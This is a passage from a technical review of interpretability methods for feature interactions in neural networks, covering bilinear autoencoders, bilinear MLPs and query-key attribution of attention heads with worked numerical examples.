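Training the SAE and the component together worked better, with an error of 0.162 against 0.275 for an ordinary SAE. Claflin also replaced the model's activations with the reconstructions and measured how far its predictions moved. The linear part alone reduced this shift by 50.9 per cent, the pair part alone by 8.6 per cent, and both together by 51.9 per cent. Claflin stresses that the pair part achieves a sixth of the total improvement with only 3 per cent of the parameters, but it adds just one percentage point to what the linear part achieves alone.

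Claflin's most direct test of interaction used texts that were formal or informal and emotional or neutral. A second SAE, trained on the pair part, produced 7,500 latents, and Claflin selected one that was especially sensitive to the four types of text. Changing its activity affected four groups of output words, such as "therefore", "devastated", "yeah" and "totally", and the effects were not additive across formality and emotion (p = 0.027). Changing the weights of the linear part had no such effect. The design is sensible, but the interaction is between groups of output words. Any fixed vector can raise or lower the logits of different words in any pattern, so even an ordinary latent could produce this result. The test would be stronger if it computed the contrast over the input features.

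### Latents that are products

Another approach puts the multiplication inside the latent. In the bilinear autoencoder of Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, each latent multiplies two linear readings of the activation:

zⱼ = (lⱼ · x)(rⱼ · x)

If lⱼ detects a duck and rⱼ detects a capybara, zⱼ is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. So zⱼ is a conjunction latent whose parts can be read from its own weights, and ordinary SAEs have no such latents.

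The autoencoder rebuilds all products of two numbers in the activation x, rather than x itself. For the small language model Qwen3-0.6B, there are about a million of these products. Dooms and Gauderis found a way to compute the error without writing the products out, and trained a dictionary in about ten minutes on a single graphics card. The dictionary generally reconstructed the products better than a top-k SAE did, even after they corrected for the fact that a small error in x roughly doubles in the products. However, they had trained the top-k SAE to rebuild x, not the products, so the comparison favored the bilinear autoencoder.

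A bilinear latent can respond to a pair of features that the network only added together, so it is not evidence that the network computed their combination. Suppose x = a·u + b·v. Multiplying the entries of x by one another creates terms in ab, and a latent with l = u and r = v responds to exactly those terms. In this case, the autoencoder does the multiplication. As with an ordinary conjunction latent, a researcher would need the interaction contrast of x to tell whether the network had computed the combination.

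Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, build latents from squares instead of products. An "atomic" latent is a single square, (w · x)², a "composite" latent is a weighted sum of a few squares, and a "quadratic" latent has no such limit. They describe the sum of two squares as a conjunction detector. But if w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular and the features have strengths a and b, then

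(w₁ · x)² + (w₂ · x)² = a² + b²,

which has an interaction contrast of zero. It separates "both" from "either" only with the help of a threshold. With a threshold of 1.5, two features at strength 1 pass with a score of 2, but so does a single feature at strength 1.3, with 1.69. A composite latent can compute a true product if it subtracts one square from another, as in the table for "star" and "coffee".

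On Qwen 3.5, the quadratic latents had the lowest error and the atomic ones the highest, so directions seem to group together in ways that single directions miss. Many of these groups may be curved features, which SAEs tile with many latents, rather than combinations of separate features. The individual latents were also unstable. Between dictionaries that differed only in their sparsity penalty, latents matched by 15 to 50 per cent, although the dictionaries as a whole captured more than 90 per cent of the same structure. It would be risky to treat the directions inside one latent as the parts from which the network builds a concept. Removing latents would test whether the network uses them, but Dooms and colleagues leave this to future work.

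### Reading interactions from the weights

All of these dictionaries fit products to activations after the fact. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, changed the network instead, so that its own computation consists of products. A bilinear MLP layer multiplies two linear readings of its input, number by number, and has no other nonlinear step. Any output of such a layer can therefore be written as

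output = Σᵢⱼ qᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ,

where qᵢⱼ comes directly from the weights. With one SAE on the layer's input and another on its output, a researcher can convert these numbers into interactions between latents. For any output latent, the result is a table showing how strongly each pair of input latents drives it, without running the model on any text.

The main example comes from a six-layer model trained on children's stories. One output latent is active on words such as "not" and "never", and makes positive words such as "good" and "safe" more likely to follow. In its table, input latents that make negative words more likely have large entries when paired with latents for negation, but tiny entries when paired with themselves. The output latent is therefore active only when both kinds of input are present, like an AND gate, and the layer changes a prediction of "bad" after a negation into a prediction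 of "good".

Pearce and colleagues simplify such tables by rewriting the output as a weighted sum of squares, Σₖ sₖ(vₖ · x)². For this latent, two squares stand out, with weights of 0.62 and −0.66. A sentiment latent alone activates both about equally, so they cancel, but when negation is added they no longer do. The "star" and "coffee" table used the same arithmetic, but here the network itself carries it out. The weighted sum of just these two squares correlates at 0.66 with the latent's activity.

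Pearce and colleagues acknowledge cherry-picking this circuit, but simple structure appears to be common. In three language models, two squares predicted most output latents with a correlation above 0.75 on inputs where the latent was active. A correlation of 0.75 leaves 44 per cent of the variance unexplained.

This goes further than any of the dictionaries towards explaining how a network computes a combination, but even a few squares can be hard to break into parts. When Pearce and colleagues analysed a network that compared handwritten digits with a fixed target image, one square accounted for nearly all of the computation. Its vector was a template that looked like the target and had no separate parts to name. In another network, though, different squares responded to the top stroke and the bottom curve of the digit 5.

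The larger obstacle is that the method needs bilinear layers. Pearce and colleagues found that using these layers reduces performance only slightly, with equal loss for the same training time and slightly worse loss for the same amount of data. But competitive language models generally use a related layer that passes one of the two readings through a nonlinear function, and for that layer the method no longer gives an exact table of interactions.

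### New combinations without products

Dictionaries can sometimes handle feature combinations without multiplication, even combinations absent from their training data. In *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) chose the concepts in advance, such as "blond hair", "blue eyes" and "on horseback". Each concept has a block of ten numbers in the code, which are zero when the concept is absent and take the same learned values whenever it is present. They trained a linear decoder on about 1,500 prompts to reconstruct the text representations that guide the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5.

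The prompts left out some combinations. In certain settings, for example, blue-eyed characters never had blond hair. El Harzli and colleagues took the code for a dark-haired character in such a setting, swapped in the block for blond hair and generated a picture. The hair colour changed in all of the more than 50 images they inspected by eye, though other details sometimes changed too. They note that hair colour may be an easy case.

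Because a block always has the same values, its ten numbers always decode to the same vector. The reconstruction is therefore a plain sum of one fixed vector per concept:

x̂ = v_blond + v_blue eyes + v_horseback + …

The experiment shows that, for attributes like these, such a sum is close enough for the image generator to produce the new combination. Larger blocks would not let this decoder express anything new, though El Harzli and colleagues propose them as a way to separate concepts more finely.

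Addition works here partly because it is already clear what each concept describes. "Blond" can only describe hair, and "blue" describes eyes. For the duck and the capybara, the list would need echo features such as "duck on top" and "duck underneath", and someone would have to know in advance that the duck's position matters.

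## Attention, where features at different positions are compared

An attention head multiplies features together, as PolySAE's decoder does, but it multiplies features at different positions. Attention is therefore a natural place for a network to compare two things, such as a banana and a colour. Blocking attention between distant patches in DINOv2 showed that the model needed it to solve anagrams, but did not show which features made one patch attend to another. Researchers have begun to identify such features in language models.

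### Where a head attends and what it copies

An attention head moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes a weight for that token and every earlier one, then copies information from them in proportion to the weights. The query-key (QK) circuit determines the weights, and the output-value (OV) circuit determines what the head copies.

Call the receiving token's position p (the query position) and a possible source's position r (the key position). The head's attention score for the two is

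s(p, r) = xₚᵀ M xᵣ,

where xₚ and xᵣ are the activations at the two positions and M is a matrix built from the head's query and key weights. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

α(p, r) = exp(s(p, r)) / Σₜ exp(s(p, t)), with t running over all available positions.

The head then adds Σᵣ α(p, r) U xᵣ to the token at p, where U is the matrix of the OV circuit.

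### What frozen attention leaves out

If the attention weights α can vary, a latent on an earlier token affects a latent on a later token in two ways. The head copies the earlier latent, and that latent also changes how much the head copies. These two effects multiply, so the arrows in an attribution graph would no longer add up to a latent's input. This is why Anthropic's first attribution graphs froze the attention weights.

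This limitation is clear when a model copies a name. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has a strong arrow from the "Sally" latents on the first mention to the output "Sally", which correctly shows that the model copied the name, but not why the heads attended to "Sally" rather than "visiting" or "sad". Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, acknowledge that such gaps make the graphs useless for many prompts. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, give the example of a multiple-choice question, where all the interesting logic is in which option the model attends to.

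The graphs also sum the contributions of all the heads behind each arrow, so two prompts can have similar arrows even if different heads did the copying.

Freezing attention is still common. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) freezes it in models that process pictures, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) freezes it in language models. The second paper notes that the resulting effects are exact but omit any influence on attention patterns.

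### Splitting a score into pairs

Kamath and colleagues' remedy, QK attribution, relies on the score being linear in each of the two activations. They trained SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, so each activation is a constant plus a sum of latents plus an error:

xₚ = d₀ + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ + e and xᵣ = d₀ + Σⱼ gⱼdⱼ + e′

Here fᵢ and gⱼ are the latents' strengths at the two positions. Multiplying out the score gives

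s(p, r) = Σᵢⱼ fᵢgⱼ (dᵢᵀ M dⱼ) + terms that involve d₀, e or e′.

Each term in the double sum comes from one pair of latents, one at the query position and one at the key position. The number dᵢᵀ M dⱼ depends only on the weights of the head and the dictionary, and it determines how strongly the pair raises or lowers the attention score. The remaining terms pair a latent with a constant, a constant with a constant, or an error with a latent, a constant or another error. All the terms add up exactly to the score, provided that any normalisation before the head is held fixed.

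Suppose the word "yellow" activates a "yellow" latent at strength 2 and an "adjective" latent at 1, and "banana" activates a "banana" latent at 3 and a "noun" latent at 1. The contributions below use invented pair weights and ignore constants and errors.

| | "Banana" (3) | "Noun" (1) |
|---|---|---|
| "Yellow" (2) | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3.0 | 2 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.2 |
| "Adjective" (1) | 1 × 3 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 1 × 0.3 = 0.3 |

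The score is 3.5, and nearly all of it comes from the pairing of "yellow" with "banana". If a "red" latent replaces "yellow" and its pair weight with "banana" is −0.5 instead of 0.5, the score falls to −2.5.

A pair's contribution is also its interaction contrast. The score is 3.5 with both "yellow" and "banana", 0.5 without "banana", 0.3 without "yellow" and 0.3 without either, so the contrast is 3.5 − 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.3 = 3.0. Measuring a contrast like this by removing SAE latents takes several runs of the model, but here it can be calculated from the weights and strengths. Two latents on the same token always have a contrast of zero in the score, so if a head responds to a conjunction on one token, an earlier layer must have computed that conjunction.

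*Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) had already split attention scores into pairs of dictionary features in a model trained on Othello. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, did the same for GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the model should continue with "Mary". They described each activation by the repeated name, the other name and which of the two came first. Many of the resulting interactions were close to zero, and the few large ones matched what researchers already knew about the circuit. This was a favourable case because Makelov and colleagues chose the features themselves.

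*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses the same expansion to separate what the weights determine from what the prompt determines. Each head has a fixed table of pair weights, and a prompt only selects and scales entries in that table.

### Which heads carry an arrow

To know which scores to explain, a researcher first has to find the heads that matter. Kamath and colleagues give every arrow a set of head loadings, which are the amounts that individual heads contribute to it. For an arrow from latent s at position pₛ to latent t at position pₜ, the loading of head h is

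aₛaₜ (dₜᵀ Uₕ dₛ) αₕ(pₜ, pₛ),

where aₛ and aₜ are the latents' strengths. A head has a high loading if it attends to the source and its OV circuit turns the direction of s into the direction of t.

This works only for latents in adjacent layers. Across more layers, information can pass through a chain of heads, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the number of layers. With 16 heads per layer and the option of bypassing them all, there are 17¹⁰ routes through ten layers, or about two trillion. SAEs at every layer break each route into single steps. But the arrows must then cross MLP layers, whose nonlinear steps transcoders had bypassed, so an arrow may hold only for the prompt in question.

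An attention computation is usually spread across several heads. Jermyn and colleagues trained a sparse replacement for an attention layer in which each unit could draw on any mixture of heads. When they restricted every unit to a single head, the replacement typically needed two to four times as many active units to reach the same accuracy.

### Is a banana yellow?

The clearest case of pairs of latents carrying a relation comes from a yes-or-no question. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" to "The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" if "red" replaces "yellow". Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence for the mechanism they expected, in which the model works out the colour of a banana and then compares it with the colour in the question.

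Working backwards from "Yes", they found "correct answer" latents, which received input from a latent for plausible properties of things. For "No", they found latents for false statements about equalities, which received input from a latent for discordant statements. Each of these was active for only one of the two questions. But the "plausible properties" and "discordant statements" latents both got strong input from the word "banana", through latents for bananas and for nouns in general. The inputs differed slightly between the questions, but the differences didn't explain the opposite results.

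In a language model of this type, tokens receive information only from earlier tokens, and "banana" comes before the colour. The activations on "banana" are therefore the same for both questions and cannot show whether the statement is true.

Different heads carried the information depending on the colour. What Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads copied it when the colour was yellow, and discordance heads copied it when the colour was red. QK attribution traced this difference to attention scores that depended mainly on pairs of latents, with the colour at the query position and the banana at the key position.

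| Pair | Effect on concordance heads' scores | Effect on discordance heads' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow with banana | Raises them | Lowers them |
| Red with banana | Lowers them | Raises them |

The two groups have different OV circuits, so concordance heads turn information about the banana into "plausible property", while discordance heads turn the same information into "discordant statement". An attribution graph with frozen attention shows an arrow from "banana" in either case, and whether the colour fits is encoded in which heads carried the information.

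Kamath and colleagues tested this account on the question about yellow by changing only the input to these heads' queries, strengthening a "red" latent and weakening a "yellow" one. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Since the colour was unchanged elsewhere in the model, this is good evidence that the comparison takes place in the heads' scores. Scaling the output of a single concordance or discordance head also changed the answer.

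Turning "No" into "Yes" took a larger intervention than the reverse. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads each check a different aspect of a statement, and that every check must pass for the model to accept it, while one clear mismatch is enough to reject it. People do something similar when they reject 24 × 4 = 1,023,331 without working out the product.

In this example, the dictionary contains the constituents, "yellow" and "banana", and the outcome, a "plausible properties" latent that is active only for the true statement. But a list of active latents doesn't explain how the model got from the constituents to the outcome, because the relation between them is in the head's weights.

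The same heads also check arithmetic, which suggests that they do more than match memorised templates for bananas. Haiku answers "Yes" to "18+5=23?" and "No" to "18+6=23?". At "23", a latent for numbers separated by intervals of 5 raises the concordance heads' attention to "5" and lowers their attention to "6". It has the opposite effect on the discordance heads. Again, the model showed no clear sign of computing the sum first.

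Kamath and colleagues call their conclusion preliminary, and it isn't clear how specific the match is. The heads may detect that yellow is the colour of bananas, or only that yellow is associated with bananas. One way to test this would be to ask the model whether the colour of a banana is "sweet".

### Several pairings at once

An attention score often combines several matches. When a text mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later repeats "Aunt Mary", Haiku continues with "Sue". Kamath and colleagues found two main pairings of latents behind the attention to "Sue". A "Mary" latent at the query position interacted with a latent for the token after "Mary" at the key position, and latents for the name of an aunt or uncle interacted with each other. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or uncle", were weak.

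The weak cross terms show that the pairings are independent. If the head had added up the evidence at each position and then multiplied the two totals, the score would have been

(Mary + aunt) × (after Mary + aunt's name),

which contains all four products. In mathematical terms, the table of contributions has a rank of at least 2, because a single product of two sums cannot produce it. Kamath and colleagues also found other contributions, including a general tendency to attend to names, which came from the constant at the query position.

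The pairings add in the score, but the softmax exponentiates the score, so their contributions multiply. Suppose that each match adds 3 to the score, and that the text also mentions a neighbour called Mary Jones and an Aunt Sally. "Sue" satisfies both conditions and scores 6, while "Jones" and "Sally" score 3 each. "Sue" then gets 91 per cent of the attention given to these three tokens. Tan and Poggio's templates also multiply in this way, so a good fit in both halves of a face counts for much more than a good fit in one.

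Kamath and colleagues tested the simpler "Aunt Sally" prompt by weakening the latents at "Sally" that represent the name of an aunt or uncle, but only in the key inputs of the relevant heads. The model then predicted generic names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally". They had to change between 3 and 10 per cent of the model's heads, apparently because later heads compensated when earlier ones stopped attending. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many.

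### What the method misses

QK attribution explains a token's score, but the attention it gets also depends on the scores of competing tokens. If three tokens have scores of 2, 0 and 0, the first gets 79 per cent of the attention. If the second token's score then rises to 2, the first token's share falls to 47 per cent, although its own score and all the contributions to it have not changed.

A large contribution can also be irrelevant. A term that pairs a query latent with the constant at the key position adds the same amount to every token's score, so it cancels in the softmax. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the contributions for every token, including negative ones, but they have no automatic way to find the competitors that mattered. If 100 latents are active on each of two tokens, there are 10,000 pairs for every head, and a researcher has to judge which of the largest contributions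 explain the result.

The analysis of "Aunt Sally" also ignores where the names are. If a text mentions several aunts, the model should probably attend to the most recent one. Many models also use rotary position embeddings, which rotate the query and key vectors by an amount that depends on their positions. The matrix M then changes with the distance between the tokens, so a pair of latents has no single fixed weight.

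The method also depends on the dictionary. Haiku correctly chooses 1945 from three possible years for the end of the Second World War. Kamath and colleagues traced the choice to heads that attend to "correct answer" latents, especially when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. The graph also pointed to latents for 1945 and for the end of the war, but reconstruction errors obscured the inputs from other tokens, so they could not fully explain how the model identified 1945 as correct.

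Makelov and colleagues' experiments show how an SAE can miss one side of a comparison. The queries of one GPT-2 head contained both names in the sentence, and removing either changed the model's preference for the correct name by about the same amount. But SAEs trained on these queries learned latents for many of the non-repeated names and few of the repeated ones, apparently because the repeated names had a slightly weaker signal. QK attribution with such a dictionary would put much of the repeated name's contribution in the error terms.

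### Counting the competing tokens

The ACC++ method addresses two of these limitations, competition and position. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) explain in four steps why a head attends from one token to another.

1. They choose a head and a pair of tokens, and write the activation at each token as the sum of what all earlier heads and MLP layers added to it.
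2. They split the head's matrix M into pairs of directions, one for the query and one for the key, using singular value decomposition. The score is then a sum of one product per pair.
3. Every combination of an earlier component and a direction is a candidate signal. They estimate how much each candidate changes the attention weight after the softmax, so a signal counts only if it favours the chosen token over its competitors.
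4. They remove the strongest candidates one at a time until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals form the explanation.

Repeating this for the heads that sent the signals produces a circuit. For models with rotary embeddings, the method applies the rotations to the activations first, so the same M works at every distance.

The circuits were much smaller than those in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, which used the earlier version of the method. For sentences like the one about Mary and John, the average circuit in Gemma 2 2B shrank from 688 components to 87, and from 7,086 connections to 215. The earlier version approximated the softmax linearly, which brought in components that the attention didn't depend on.

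ACC++ doesn't use an SAE, so it has no reconstruction error, but its directions may be harder to interpret. Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each signal from the texts where it was strongest, then tested the description on a mixture of such texts and random ones. They counted a signal as interpretable if its description fit the texts with a strong signal reliably more often than the random ones, which is a fairly lenient criterion. The share of interpretable signals was 63 per cent in GPT-2 small, 50 per cent in Pythia-160M and 31 per cent in Gemma 2 2B.

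The circuits also varied with the prompt. GPT-2 used different signals depending on the order of the names, while Pythia was more sensitive to the wording. When the sentences were in different languages, the same heads often took part but received different signals, which a diagram of only the connections between heads would not show.

Other new methods also include attention in the circuit. In *Every Component is a Lookup*, Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026) trace credit backwards through a head's queries, keys and values separately, and recovered three known connections between heads in GPT-2 small. They score a contribution as zero if it is equal for every token, since it cannot change the attention. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs, built by the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, that have separate nodes for attention in the language model Qwen3-1.7B.

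### Finding the directions that match

A researcher who already suspects what a head compares can look for it without a dictionary. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, collect many queries q, each with a key k⁺ that matches it in some property and a key k⁻ that doesn't. They then compute

ΔC = average of q(k⁺)ᵀ − average of q(k⁻)ᵀ.

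Each average is a table of products between the query's numbers and the key's numbers. If one number codes the property as +1 or −1, its average product is 1 for matching keys and −1 for the others, so the difference is 2. A second number that is always 1 has an average product of 1 in both tables, so its difference is 0. Singular value decomposition estimates the rank of ΔC, which shows how many dimensions the head uses to compare the property, and also gives their directions.

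Lee and colleagues first trained single attention heads on artificial data with two known properties. The method recovered the right number of dimensions for each property as long as the head had room for both. When it didn't, the head compressed them into overlapping dimensions, and the estimates were wrong.

Lee and colleagues then studied binding in Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model texts that put nine items in labelled boxes and asked it, for instance, which box the jam was in. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had found that models can retrieve the answer by the item's place in the order or by its identity. Lee and colleagues located both signals in the heads that attended to the right box. Matching by order usually took two or three dimensions, and matching by identity took nine or ten.

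Swapping either the order signals or the identity signals of two boxes moved some of the attention from the correct box to the wrong one, and swapping both moved most of it. Random directions had almost no effect, and the order signal also worked for items that Lee and colleagues hadn't used to find it. These results support the idea, raised by the experiments on identifier vectors, that the model stores matching labels on separate tokens and compares them in a small part of the query-key space.

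A few shared dimensions describe this comparison more compactly than pairs of latents would. If an SAE had one latent for each of the nine places in the order, QK attribution could produce 81 pairs, and a researcher would have to notice that only the nine matching ones raise the score. But contrastive covariances find only properties that someone has thought to test, and they left part of the attention scores unexplained.

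### One head on many kinds of text

An explanation based on one prompt may not describe what a head does in general. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) built a tool for viewing a head's behaviour across many texts, together with its QK and OV attributions. They found a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that matches rhymes. At the end of "gleam", it attends to the line break after "dream", because a latent for the vowel sound at the query position interacts with a latent for a line break after that sound. The OV circuit then copies the line break. The copying is the same as in the "Aunt Sally" example, and only the comparison differs.

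Another head has at least three unrelated uses. It links parts of long words, links line breaks, and links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". The largest pairs of latents suggested that the head would link the tokens of every year from 1000 to 1999. But when Luger and colleagues tried different years in a fixed prompt, it attended strongly only for years up to 1986. A correct list of pairs for one year did not show which other years the head would link.

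Pairs of latents can also make one mechanism look like several. The head that selects multiple-choice answers uses a "correct answer" latent, but on other texts it uses latents for other relevant content, such as the sentiment of a review. These latents have nearly perpendicular directions in the residual stream, but the head's key weights bring them close together. This suggests that the head applies the same general rule to all of them, as Luger and colleagues think, though they aren't certain.

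Their best evidence of a relation comes from a head that attends to cities outside a named country. They generated 185 sentences stating that five cities were all in a certain country, when one was not. In 98 per cent of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its cities were slightly similar, with an average cosine of 0.17. The head's weights reversed this, giving the country's query a cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and about zero with the keys of others. The same weights therefore make this comparison for many countries, which separate templates for each country and city would not do.

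On ordinary text, the pattern was harder to recognise. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the unrelated word "a". QK attribution showed that a latent for Zambia was active on "a", and Luger and colleagues found that an earlier head had put it there after attending to the name of a Zambian charity. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. The comparison could not be seen from the words alone, because the model had stored one side of it on "a".

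Transcoders break MLP layers into simple units, but Luger and colleagues still have no way to do the same for attention layers. Some heads may compare so many dimensions at once that even the right unit would be hard to describe. They also studied only one pair of tokens at a time, so they could not detect rules that depend on competition between tokens, such as attending to one kind of token only if another is absent.

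In December 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining networks by breaking them into components. The team now gives more weight to research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.
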